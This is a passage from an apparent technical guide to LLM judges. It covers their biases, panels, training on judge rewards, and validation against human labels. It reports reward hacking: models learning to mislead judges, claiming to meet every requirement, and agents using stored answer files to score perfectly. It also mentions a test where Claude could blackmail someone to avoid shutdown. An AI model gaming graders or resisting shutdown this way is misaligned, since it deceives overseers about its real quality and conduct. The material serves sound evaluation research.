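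One remedy is to make the outputs equally long. Zarei and colleagues had a program count the words in each summary and send it back for revision until it was close to a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary then won 57% of decided pairs, and the average difference in length fell to about one word. If a developer can't control the outputs' length, a statistical model can estimate how length affects the verdicts and predict what they would have been at equal length. Both remedies can remove a real advantage if the longer answers are better because they are more complete.

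Length bias is most dangerous when a developer compares two versions of a system and the new one writes longer answers. It also raises the measured accuracy of a wordy system, and it can hide faults in long answers from a developer who reads only the outputs the judge marks as failures.

### Preference for a judge's own or related outputs

A judge may pick its own answers because they are better, so a high win rate for itself isn't enough to show bias. Awuni and colleagues separated the two explanations by writing a judge's average support for a model family as:

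support = 0.5 + quality of the family + extra support from this judge

Comparing how much different judges support the same model family is a better test of a judge's bias toward its own family than comparing one judge's support for different families, because the family's quality cancels out. On this test, Qwen and Yi each gave their own family 7.6 points of extra support, and the extra support ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families in the study. Comparing one judge's support for different families mixes quality with bias, and it made Qwen look strongly biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased.

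Familiarity may explain much of this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

Some judges favor their own outputs even when the criteria are precise and pass-or-fail. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then compared their verdicts with the real results. Among tests that the programs failed, GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass 20 times as often for its own programs as for those of unrelated models. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen3 235B showed no clear preference for its own programs.

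GPT-5's ratio probably overstates its bias. It judged 97% of tests correctly, so the ratio compares two kinds of rare mistake, and faults in its own programs may be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty groups and zero in the easiest. Roytburg and colleagues, cited in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. The size of the real bias is still in dispute, though difficulty doesn't explain all of the effect in GPT-5.

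Even a judge's modest preference for itself can change the order of closely matched systems, because the size of the preference differs between judges and models. After adjusting for GPT-5's general leniency, Pombal and colleagues found that it scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. Llama 4 judges showed no strong preference for themselves.

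Self-preference matters less when a developer compares two versions built on the same model, since the judge is likely to inflate both scores by a similar amount. But if the new version switches to the judge's own model, its score may rise several points without the outputs being any better. Self-preference also makes a judge worse at finding problems in its own outputs, because it is more likely to pass faulty ones.

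Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to reduce the bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that revealing this information changed the bias by only about 8%, and that removing the rubric didn't weaken it. A judge from an unrelated model family is a better choice, but it may still share training data with the evaluated model.

### Prompt wording and example verdicts

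Small changes to the judge's instructions can change its verdicts in unexpected ways. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to one prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never used it, but the share of pairs on which its choice depended on the order in which the two were presented rose from 53% to 70%.

The examples in a judge's prompt can have an even larger effect. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested a judge that compared answers about videos with reference answers. Its prompt contained four examples, each with a verdict of "Yes" (accept) or "No" (reject). With three "Yes" examples and one "No", measured accuracy on the NExT-QA benchmark was 82.2%, which was 26.8 points above the average for the other sets of examples. On a second benchmark, the increase was 15.6 points. Three "No" examples and one "Yes" did not cause a corresponding drop.

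The model that answered the questions also received the examples, which could have improved its answers. To rule this out, Ahmad and colleagues looked at 200 NExT-QA answers that were identical whichever examples the prompt contained. Two people, with another language model settling their disagreements, accepted 56.5% of these answers. The judge accepted 86% with the mostly "Yes" examples and 58% with the mostly "No" ones. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so the "Yes" examples reinforced this tendency while the "No" examples had to overcome it.

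This is strong evidence that examples can inflate a score, but weaker evidence that they can't lower one. The study used one small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, and only one set of examples for each skew. The mostly "Yes" set also had a different mix of question types, and nobody has tested a more extreme skew towards "No".

The choice of examples matters even without a deliberate skew. When the prompt contained a single example, measured accuracy on NExT-QA varied by 18 points depending on which of five examples was used. One of them seemed to improve accuracy by 16 points over a prompt without examples, but the average gain across all five was 6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the verdicts in the examples and averaging over at least four sets of examples.

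Balanced examples can correct a judge's estimate of overall accuracy without making its individual verdicts reliable. With one balanced set, the judge accepted 55.5% of the 200 answers, almost the same share as the human graders, because the 40 answers it wrongly accepted nearly offset the 42 it wrongly rejected. It still missed almost half of the faulty answers, compared with about three quarters when the examples were mostly "Yes".

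Using the same judge prompt to compare two versions prevents a change in the prompt's wording from looking like progress, but it doesn't show whether the result depends on that wording. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) therefore keeps the models' responses fixed and checks whether a reported result holds under other reasonable judge setups.

### Overconfidence, and a correction for several biases at once

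A judge can also state its confidence, for example a 90% probability that answer A is better. It is overconfident if people agree with fewer than 90% of such verdicts. In finding problems, overconfidence does the most harm when people review only the cases in which the judge is unsure, because they never see its confident mistakes. Overconfidence alone doesn't change an accuracy figure that only counts passes and failures, because that figure doesn't use the stated confidence.

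Applying the same correction to a judge's confidence in every verdict may not be enough. A judge could be overconfident when it favours the longer answer and underconfident when it favours the shorter one, so that its confidence looks right on average. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats order, length and family bias as cases in which the judge's confidence is wrong for an identifiable group of comparisons. It introduces CaLLM, a method that corrects the confidence separately for each group.

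CaLLM first has the judge estimate the probability that the first answer is better. It then converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its content and style, and calculates the difference between the two lists. A separate program learns from human-labeled comparisons where the judge's confidence tends to be too high or too low, and adjusts that confidence without changing the judge itself.

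The researchers tested CaLLM on five sets of comparisons, with Muse-Glimmer-30B as the main judge. They measured the largest mismatch between the judge's confidence and human preferences in any group. CaLLM reduced this mismatch by a median of 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for model family, compared with at most 36%, 22% and 31% for the other methods. It also raised the judge's agreement with human preferences by an average of 4.6 percentage points. When the researchers told the program directly which answer was longer, the length error fell by a further third on average.

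CaLLM needs many human labels to work well. After correction, the order error was 2.8% on the largest set (73,900 comparisons) but 13.4% on the smallest (709). The method also can't protect groups that are missing from the labelled data, and it copies any bias in the labels, such as a preference for long answers regardless of quality. It can improve comparisons between versions, but it works only on pairs and doesn't estimate how often a system is right.

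### When a panel of judges helps

Combining different judges can reduce errors that remain when one judge is rerun. *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows mathematically that more test items and more outputs per item reduce the random error in a score, but only more judges reduce the error due to the choice of judge. However, the calculation assumes that the average of all available judges is unbiased, so it doesn't account for errors they share.

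Shared errors turn out to be common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority answer counted as correct. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with this formula:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

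Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges would not raise this number above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one.

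The panel's majority vote was about as accurate as the best single judge on one dataset (72.0% against 71.8%) and less accurate on the other two (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). On the first dataset, the panel's unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Agreement among judges is therefore poor evidence for an absolute accuracy claim.

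Panels are more useful when their members have different biases. If each judge favours its own model family, for instance, these preferences partly cancel. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five families reduced self-preference without losing accuracy, though some bias remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the number of families. The mix of judges still affects results. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's members altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families.

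A panel is also a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. If the developer has enough human labels to find out, one good judge may be cheaper and more accurate. Disagreement within a panel can help people find problems by showing them which criteria are unclear. When Pombal and colleagues removed the criteria on which judges disagreed most, self-preference fell.

### An automated search for unknown biases

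All of these remedies except CaLLM start from a known bias. Lai and colleagues built BiasScope to look for unknown ones. It begins with seven known biases and pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. A second model, the "teacher", rewrites each wrong answer to appeal to one of the biases while trying to keep it wrong. The judge then compares the answers and explains its choices. When it picks the wrong answer, it explains its reasoning further, and the teacher uses these explanations to propose new biases.

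BiasScope then tests each proposal on separate questions. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers to appeal to the suspected bias, and if the judge makes more mistakes than before, BiasScope adds the bias to the list. It repeats the search for up to four rounds.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. These included overvaluing new or unusual information and preferring answers that exactly match a source's wording. On average, the rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points.

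The rewrites misled the judges, but the number of biases is less certain. BiasScope keeps any bias that raises the error rate at all, so some may be due to chance. Length also accounts for part of the effect. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, rewriting raised the error rate from 25% to 46%, but only to 28% when the researchers cut the rewritten answers to about the length of the originals. Cutting them may also have removed some of the misleading material.

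Lai and colleagues also used ten biases found in a very small model to build a harder test for stronger judges. They kept only rewritten answers that had led another model to choose wrongly in both orders, and people checked the results. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 75% of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.6 20% of the time. This shows that weaknesses found in a small model can carry over to much stronger ones, and that some judges are far less susceptible than others. The rates don't show how often the judges fail in normal use, because the researchers selected the questions for their difficulty.

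## Using judge scores to fine-tune a model

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to fine-tune a model on tasks that no program can grade, sometimes very cheaply. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a 50-step training run in which the judge cost about $12. But training also rewards the model for answers that the judge mistakenly scores highly, so the judge's scores become a less reliable measure of that model.

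### How verdicts become training

The simplest method is filtering. The judge grades a set of example answers, and the developer discards those that fail and fine-tunes the model on the rest. In best-of-N selection, the model generates several answers to each prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The developer can train on the selected answers or show them to users.

Training on preference pairs also uses the losing answers. The judge picks the better of two answers, and a method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the model more likely to write that answer and less likely to write the other.

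In reinforcement learning, the judge grades new answers as the model produces them. In a common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes a group of perhaps 8 or 16 answers to the same prompt. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Only differences within the group matter, so a judge that gives every answer 8 out of 10 provides no training signal, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) shows.

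A reward model can do the same job as a judge. Developers train it on many comparisons, often made by people, to score any answer. It usually gives no reasons, and developers must retrain it to change its standards. A prompted judge follows a written rubric that developers can edit, and it can explain its scores. The two now overlap more, because developers also fine-tune judges and some reward models write a critique before they score. A model can over-optimise against either in the same way.

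### From a rubric to a single reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity quickly can cause harm.

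Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about pitfalls to avoid 0.9. Suppose one answer recommends the partial dose and explains why, while another calculates the 780 correctly and recommends giving all of it.

| Criterion | Weight | Partial dose | Full dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
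| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Explains what the base deficit indicates | 0.3 | Not met | Not met |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Met | Not met |
| Total weight met | 5.3 possible | 5.0 | 1.7 |

The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. The partial-dose answer gets 5.0 / 5.3 = 0.94, and the full-dose answer gets 1.7 / 5.3 = 0.32.

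A judge might wrongly give the full-dose answer credit for the fourth criterion because the answer shows the calculation. This would raise the answer's reward to 0.45. If every answer in a GRPO group recommended the full dose, the one that received this credit could score above the group's average, and training would make the model more likely to produce it.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) instead gives a reward of 1 only if an answer meets every criterion, and 0 otherwise, so both answers in the table would get 0. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10, which worked best overall. This improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, the test of medical conversations, compared with training on a single score without a rubric. But GPT-4o mini graded that test as well as supplying the training rewards, so part of the gain may come from learning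 what GPT-4o mini scores highly. The improvement of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test with an answer key is smaller but more convincing.

### Why training makes the judge a worse measure

A developer who filters training data with an imperfect judge will keep some faulty outputs. Suppose the judge is the one from the first section's example, which passes 95% of correct outputs and 10% of faulty ones. On questions that the model answers correctly half the time, about 90% of the answers that pass are correct. On hard questions that it answers correctly only 5% of the time, 1,000 answers include 50 correct ones and 950 wrong ones. The judge passes about 48 of the correct answers and 95 of the wrong ones, so two thirds of the resulting training examples are wrong answers that this judge overrates.

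Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times. Good answers and overrated ones both earn high rewards, and if the overrated ones are easier to produce, the model will tend towards them. The judge's original 10% error rate applied to the faulty answers the model wrote before training. As the model learns to write faulty answers that pass, the error rate rises even though the judge hasn't changed. A rising score can therefore mean that the model is writing better answers, exploiting the judge more successfully, or both.

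Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which the gap between a reward model's scores and true quality grew predictably as optimisation became stronger. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the problem in both best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning.

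According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a judge that consistently fails good answers tends to slow learning, while one that passes bad answers in an exploitable pattern can stop progress or make performance collapse. MagicSchool's analysts could accept more missed faults in return for fewer false flags, but a judge tuned that way could be dangerous as a training reward because it would pass more bad answers.

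### Judge scores and true accuracy during training

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared judge scores with verified accuracy as training proceeded. Small models learned to solve school mathematics problems, with rewards from judges that saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. Wang also checked the models' answers to 200 separate problems against the answer key. These are the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, before training and after 150 steps:

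| Training judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

When the answer key supplied the reward instead, the model's accuracy stayed at about 32%, so the judges probably caused the declines. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 percentage points when rewarded using the answer key, but no judge raised its average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage. The wrong answers that judges accepted were often fluent. The strongest judge in the table accepted one in which the larger model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

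Wang's models were very small, but Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern with a larger model and open-ended questions. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to apply the rubrics. A panel of three newer models from different companies regraded the answers, but its grades were not used in training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria.

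During training, the weak judge's scores rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the weak judge had just begun to credit. At first, all three panel members rejected 39% of these credits on medical questions, but by the end they rejected 65%. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that an answer never stated, and accepted material that was merely on the right topic.

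On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end. The weak judge's own scores peaked at or near the final step, so someone relying on them would have had no reason to stop early. The general pattern is more certain than the exact figures, because the panel consists of LLM judges and the researchers ran each setup only once.

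A better judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They then used these judges to train other models. When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, most models eventually received the maximum score from their training judge, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Using larger judges delayed this fall but didn't prevent it.

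When the judges reasoned before scoring, the standard's scores kept rising too. But the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these models and found that it had learned to mislead judges instead of doing the task. Its outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training and preferred the model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Researchers have also obtained high judge scores by giving the same answer to every question.

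These differences were hard to predict from the judges' agreement with the standard. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 0.86. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) also describes accuracy on judge benchmarks as a poor predictor of training results. It tests a reward by training a model with it, then comparing that model with ones trained on random rewards and on an answer key.

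Over-optimisation can also occur without any change to a model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), an optimiser repeatedly used a language model to rewrite other systems' prompts and kept the versions that scored best. In one task, the share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, although the system had not become better at finding defects. In another case, faulty labels made correct warnings about missing tax clauses look like mistakes, so the optimiser deleted the rules that produced them.

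### When the rubric rewards the wrong thing

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves out important faults. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the one trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

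About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the model's answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims. This suggests the model earned rewards by adding material, though the researchers didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent the problem.

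Adding penalties may not be enough, because someone has to predict which mistakes the model will make. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their machine-written rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. Penalties work better against tricks the developer has already seen. For example, the model in *AdvancedIF* began to mislead the judge by adding statements that its answer met every requirement. The developers trained the judge further and added two criteria for detecting such tricks, which solved the problem in their experiments.

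### Two studies of whether improvements carry over

Two studies from 2026 show how much the choice of tests matters when developers train a model to behave better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop training methods to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, unsupported claims and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the agents tried to improve the models' scores on three to five benchmarks, some of which used LLM judges.

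Several features of the study made it hard to succeed by exploiting one benchmark. The agents' overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks but made no progress on a third scored zero. The agents couldn't see the test questions and didn't know about an additional benchmark the researchers held back. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

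Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on the held-back benchmark. The methods reduced most of the failures in conversations run by the auditing tool Petri, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The study covered only failures that already had benchmarks, and it didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

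*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that placed Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. The researchers generated scenarios that closely resembled the test, used an LLM judge to select about 10,000 responses without misconduct, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Misconduct on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with Anthropic's preference model, a type of reward model, worked less well, probably because that model was a poor guide to good behaviour in these situations.

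The researchers then had the model explain its ethical reasoning in the training responses, which reduced misconduct on the test to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, so the low test score had become a poor indicator of how the model would behave elsewhere. A much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, produced the same improvement on the test and better results in the audits.

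### Safeguards

Developers need at least one measure of quality that isn't used in training. A different judge is the easiest to add. For example, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) trains models with one of two smaller judges and uses the stronger GPT-OSS-120B only for evaluation. If the training judge's scores rise while the other judge's stay flat, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. If both rise, the model may have improved, but the judges may also share a weakness, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

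Persuasive wording doesn't affect checks run by code, such as software tests. Wahi's system therefore rejects any change that fails such a check, even if the judge approves it. Over about 50 rounds, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes, including one that had reduced a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Such checks can also supply part of the training reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites research in which a mixture of code-checked and rubric rewards worked better than either alone.

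Models can also exploit gaps in these checks. In Wahi's early tests, agents found stored answer files and scored 100% on a task, compared with 68% without the files. Wahi now includes a test case that no honest answer can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

Developers also need human-labelled items that they keep out of the training data and the judge's prompt, and don't use to choose which version to keep. Wahi tuned a judge until it matched the expert score exactly on 80% of 15 software projects, but it did so on only 52% of the full set of 54. Many of the additional labels came from another model, which may explain part of the drop. Chen and colleagues avoided reusing their final test by choosing methods with the held-back benchmark and saving the Petri audits for last. Even after good results on unseen items, a release needs a final human evaluation.

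Developers can save versions of the model throughout training and use a separate validation set to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers while it can see the rubric, and the signal compares how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learns what the rubric requires, the two probabilities get closer. In all four main training runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. It indicates when the model has stopped learning from the rubric, but it can't detect faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

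Judges need retesting as the models they grade change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to choose between right and wrong mathematics answers from older, weaker models. When the judges graded answers from newer, stronger models, their accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on the newer answers raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points, with little loss on the older ones. Nearly all the judges also did worse, by up to 10.2 points, on questions that weren't in their training data.

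Reinforcement learning can require retesting the judge within a single run. In Wang's study, the Qwen2.5 3B judge accepted 27% of the smaller model's wrong answers before training and 86% after the first 100 steps. As with the regression tests described earlier, regrading old answers can't reveal such a change. A useful retest needs outputs from the current version of the model, with human labels or an answer key where one exists.

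## Testing a judge against human labels

Before relying on a judge, a developer should find out how well its verdicts match those of qualified people. The developer takes a random sample of outputs, has people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and runs the judge on the same outputs. The sample should exclude outputs used in the judge's prompt or to improve its rubric.

Developers usually report raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. This figure makes most judges look better than they are, especially when faults are rare.

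### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose people pass 90 of 100 outputs. A judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time, although it finds none of the faults. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. In this example, people pass 90% of outputs and the judge passes 100%. By chance, both would pass an output 90% of the time (0.90 × 1.00) and never both fail it (0.10 × 0). Chance agreement is therefore 90%, the same as observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

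A second judge also agrees with people on 90 of the 100 outputs, but it finds some faults:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Human fails | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

By chance, the judge and the human would both pass the same output 79.2% of the time (0.90 × 0.88) and both fail it 1.2% of the time (0.10 × 0.12), which totals 80.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.49. The two judges have the same raw agreement, but only the second is useful.

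Kappa depends on how common faults are, so a figure from one set of outputs may not apply to another. The judge in the first section's example passed 95% of correct outputs and failed 90% of faulty ones. When 1% of outputs are faulty, its raw agreement is 95% and its kappa is only 0.25, even though it is a useful filter. A judge that passed everything would have a raw agreement of 99%. If half the outputs were faulty, the same judge from the example would have a raw agreement of 92.5% and a kappa of 0.85. Developers often add faults to a test set so that there are enough to count, which can make kappa much higher than it would be on ordinary traffic. They should therefore also report sensitivity and specificity, which don't depend on how common faults are.

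### How 21 judges scored on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues measured raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges, which made about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. They used three sets of paired answers. MT-Bench records which of two chatbot answers people preferred. In JudgeBench, one answer is objectively correct. RewardBench pairs a good answer with a worse one.

| Benchmark | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
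|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was between 33.8 and 41.3 points below its raw agreement. Chance agreement can't explain all of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance. They put chance agreement at about a third because MT-Bench has three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie). At that rate, a judge with 85% raw agreement would have a kappa of about 0.78, but the judges near 85% had kappas of only about 0.5.

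The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. When calculating raw agreement, Norman and colleagues left out pairs that people had called ties, but they appear to have included them in kappa. The figures from the original MT-Bench study, given in the first section, fit this explanation. With ties included, GPT-4's 66% agreement with people corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49, and the 63% agreement among people to about 0.45. A modest kappa on MT-Bench may therefore reflect differences in people's preferences rather than a poor judge.

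The benchmarks also ranked the judges very differently. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (the paper's abstract gives 14). MT-Bench scores are so close that a difference of 0.01 can move a judge by a place or more. MT-Bench measures preference, while JudgeBench measures whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a kappa of about 0.45 on MT-Bench but score 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench, so MT-Bench would be almost no help to a developer choosing among them to measure accuracy.

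Repeatability is an even worse guide. Qwen 3 8B, the highly repeatable but biased judge mentioned earlier, had a kappa of only 0.29 on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 out of 1, but the win rate of the answer shown first was 12.5 percentage points away from 50%. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend testing order bias and repeatability together, and using at least one benchmark of preference and one of correctness. They switched off or limited reasoning in models that normally reason before answering, so these judges might perform differently in normal use.

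### Correlation, and comparing judges with people

When a judge gives scores on a scale, developers often report correlation, which measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's. Correlation ignores a constant error. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people's scores could be 0.95 and its kappa only 0.45. Such a judge could rank systems correctly but would badly understate their accuracy.

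Han and colleagues at Nvidia tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers from question-answering systems. The judges and three trained annotators scored every answer as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. Thirty-six of the judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score.

The researchers then checked whether each judge agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The annotators' average kappa was 0.801. For each judge, they calculated kappa for every pair in a group of the judge and the three annotators. They called the judge "human-like" if the group's average was within one standard deviation of the human average. Twenty-three judges were in this range, and four more were above it. The other nine had passed only the correlation test. GPT-4o, for example, had a correlation of 0.82, but its kappa of 0.73 was about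 one and a half standard deviations below the human average.

The boundaries between these groups are rough because a standard deviation based on three annotators is imprecise. A cutoff of half a standard deviation would have put 18 judges in the top two groups, and a cutoff of one and a half would have put 29 there. Han and colleagues couldn't tell whether the four highest-scoring judges were more reliable than individual people or were ignoring subtleties on which people reasonably differ.

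A high score on this task doesn't make a judge good at others. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest kappa of the 54 judges, but in Norman and colleagues' study it came 20th of 21 on MT-Bench and last on JudgeBench. Unlike the judges on JudgeBench, Han and colleagues' judges had a reference answer. Mixtral also graded some of its own answers in their study, which may have raised its kappa.

### The alternative annotator test

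The kappa a judge needs depends on the task, so kappa alone isn't enough to decide whether a judge can replace a person. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes making this decision with a statistical test of whether the judge represents a group of people about as well as a member of the group does.

At least three people and the judge label the same outputs, usually 50 to 100 of them. The developer then sets one person aside, say Anna, and compares her labels and the judge's with those of the remaining people. On each output, whichever of the two matches more of the remaining people does better. The developer calculates two figures:

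- the share of outputs on which the judge did at least as well as Anna
- the share of outputs on which Anna did at least as well as the judge

Suppose the judge did better on 14 of 100 outputs, Anna did better on 18, and they tied on 68. Ties count for both, so the judge's figure is 82% and Anna's is 86%.

A judge is much cheaper than a person, so it may be worth using even if it is slightly worse. The test therefore subtracts a cost allowance, ε, from Anna's figure. The null hypothesis, which the judge's results have to refute, is:

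judge's figure ≤ Anna's figure − ε

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. With an ε of 0.2, the judge has to beat 66%, and its 82% is high enough to reject the null hypothesis (p ≈ 0.003). With an ε of 0.1, it has to beat 76%, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15).

The developer repeats the comparison, setting aside each of the other people in turn, and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people in these tests.

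If a judge passes, the developer can say that it is a reasonable alternative to recruiting another person of the same kind, for this task and this cost allowance. A pass doesn't show that the judge is as good as that person. The allowance, ε, is largest for experts because their time costs the most, although mistakes may also matter most in their fields. The choice of ε can decide the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four judges, almost all of them passed on almost every dataset with an ε above 0.3, and almost none passed with an ε below 0.05. A pass also doesn't show that the judge's average score is accurate, since a judge can agree closely with people and still make most of its errors in the same direction.

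Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024. Without examples in their prompts, none of the models passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of graded summaries. Results also varied between criteria within a dataset, so developers should test a judge separately on each criterion. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the judges that could process images passed on questions about colour but struggled with the lesion's shape.

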